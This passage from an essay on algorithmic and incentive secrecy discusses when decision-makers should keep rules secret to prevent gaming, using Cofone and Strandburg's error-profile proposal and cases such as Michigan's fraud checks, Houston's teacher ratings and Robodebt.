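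In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer make a good argument for keeping people unsure of the rule. They study a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier for her, while her employer does not. If the employer pays equally for both, she can just do the easier one.

Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. Her employer tells her that a coin toss will choose one task after she has finished, and that she will get £20 for each hour she spent on it. If she spends all ten hours on one task, she has an even chance of £200 or nothing. If she spends five hours on each, she gets £100 for certain. The average pay is £100 either way, so a worker who dislikes risk will divide her time. Exams work similarly, since students who don't know which topics will come up have to revise them all.

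Vague incentives are most likely to beat clear ones when the employer badly needs both tasks and the worker only slightly prefers one of them. If her performance is hard to measure, the lottery may just add to the risk she already carries. This vagueness is also much more limited than the secrecy in most of the earlier cases. The worker knows what the employer might measure and how it will choose, whereas Michigan's benefit claimants did not know that they were answering questions about fraud.

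### Secrecy as cover for a poor proxy

These models mostly assume that the decision-maker is trying to make good decisions. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, drop that assumption and argue that public bodies, and some private companies, make decisions on behalf of the public but may put their own interests first. An agency might choose a proxy because it is cheap or brings in money, then say the rule must stay secret to prevent gaming. A claim of trade secrecy, like the one that protected Houston's teacher ratings, can serve the same purpose.

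Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as undesirable behaviour that wins people benefits they don't deserve, so someone who uses a published rule to avoid an unjustified refusal is not gaming it. They also think people have less power to game most rules than decision-makers suggest, so they don't want courts and regulators to accept decision-makers' claims about gaming at face value.

They accept that disclosure can do harm. Gaming wastes people's time and can make a score less informative, so that the decision-maker has to screen people in other ways or make worse decisions. They conclude that some secrecy is justified, but much less than people commonly assume.

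The case for secrecy is strongest when a proxy is accurate, very easy to fake and has no good replacement. Suppose a tax authority has found that false expense claims are often round numbers. Anyone who knew this could write £497 instead of £500. In the Kenyan model, c would be close to zero, so a robust published rule would give round numbers almost no weight and the authority would lose the clue. Keeping the rule secret seems reasonable, provided that somebody checks whether it finds false claims and how many honest people it flags.

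### Error profiles

Such a check does not require the formula. Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at a system's error profile, which shows how its mistakes are split by type and by group of people.

Suppose an agency uses a secret rule to check 10,000 benefit claims, of which 9,000 are honest and 1,000 are fraudulent. It wrongly accuses 1,800 honest claimants (20%) and misses 50 fraudulent claims (5%). The rate of wrongful accusation is 15% for the 8,000 honest claimants who are native speakers of the country's language and 60% for the other 1,000. If the agency keeps the fines it collects, most of its mistakes bring in money. The difference between language groups suggests that the agency may be treating misunderstandings of the form as lies.

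Neither a lopsided error profile nor a large difference between groups proves bad faith. A smoke alarm, for example, should give many false alarms, because missing a fire is far worse. Cofone and Strandburg therefore treat either pattern as grounds for a rebuttable presumption, under which the decision-maker would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. Publishing the error profile raises few worries about gaming, since knowing that 20% of honest people face false accusations does not help anyone commit fraud.

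The weak point is that someone has to know the right answer in each case. For example, an auditor who checked the hospital score only against patients' later bills would have missed its bias. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

An error profile is therefore only as reliable as the measure of truth used to calculate it, and a decision-maker that calculates its own profile can choose a measure that makes it look good. For fraud checks, it would be better for independent investigators to examine a random sample of claims, including ones the system did not flag. This would cost much less than Michigan later paid in refunds and settlements.

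### Who should see what

Disclosure can be partial. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish the people a system judges, who may use information to game it or to improve themselves, from competitors, who may copy the system or build on it. The wider public mainly needs to know how good the decisions are. An agency could publish the system's error profile, tell each person what data it used about them, and show the full formula only to a court or regulator.

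Disclosure can also happen in stages. A worrying error profile would first lead to a demand for an explanation, and a poor explanation would lead to more disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg think that even when the risk of gaming is real, decision-makers can usually reveal facts such as what data they trained a system on and its main design choices.

Showing the formula only to a regulator is less helpful to someone who needs to challenge a particular decision. A Houston teacher, for example, would still have needed a way to check her own score, perhaps through an expert who could examine the formula and the data in confidence.

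### Overseers with their own interests

Selective disclosure works only if whoever sees the secret rule acts for the public. A regulator may instead want to protect a local industry, avoid a fight with a powerful company or hide its own earlier mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg warn against assuming that the people who build, run or are judged by these systems act in society's best interest, and the same caution should apply to the officials who supervise them.

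The national authorities that approved diesel cars had to consider local carmakers. An honest overseer can also fail if it depends on the organisation it supervises, as Australia's Ombudsman did with Robodebt.

A second overseer with different interests would help, especially if it could collect its own data, as the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars did. Universities and campaign groups can do some of this work if the law gives them access. Regulators could also publish their reasons whenever they accept a claim of secrecy, so that outsiders could at least see how often regulators accept such claims and from whom.

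Another safeguard is to publish a secret rule once it is out of date. People can't game last year's fraud check if the agency has replaced it, but researchers can still find out whom it harmed. The English court reasoned similarly about the carmakers' old engine settings. Delayed publication is less useful for a rule that hardly changes from year to year, and it comes too late for people who need to appeal now.
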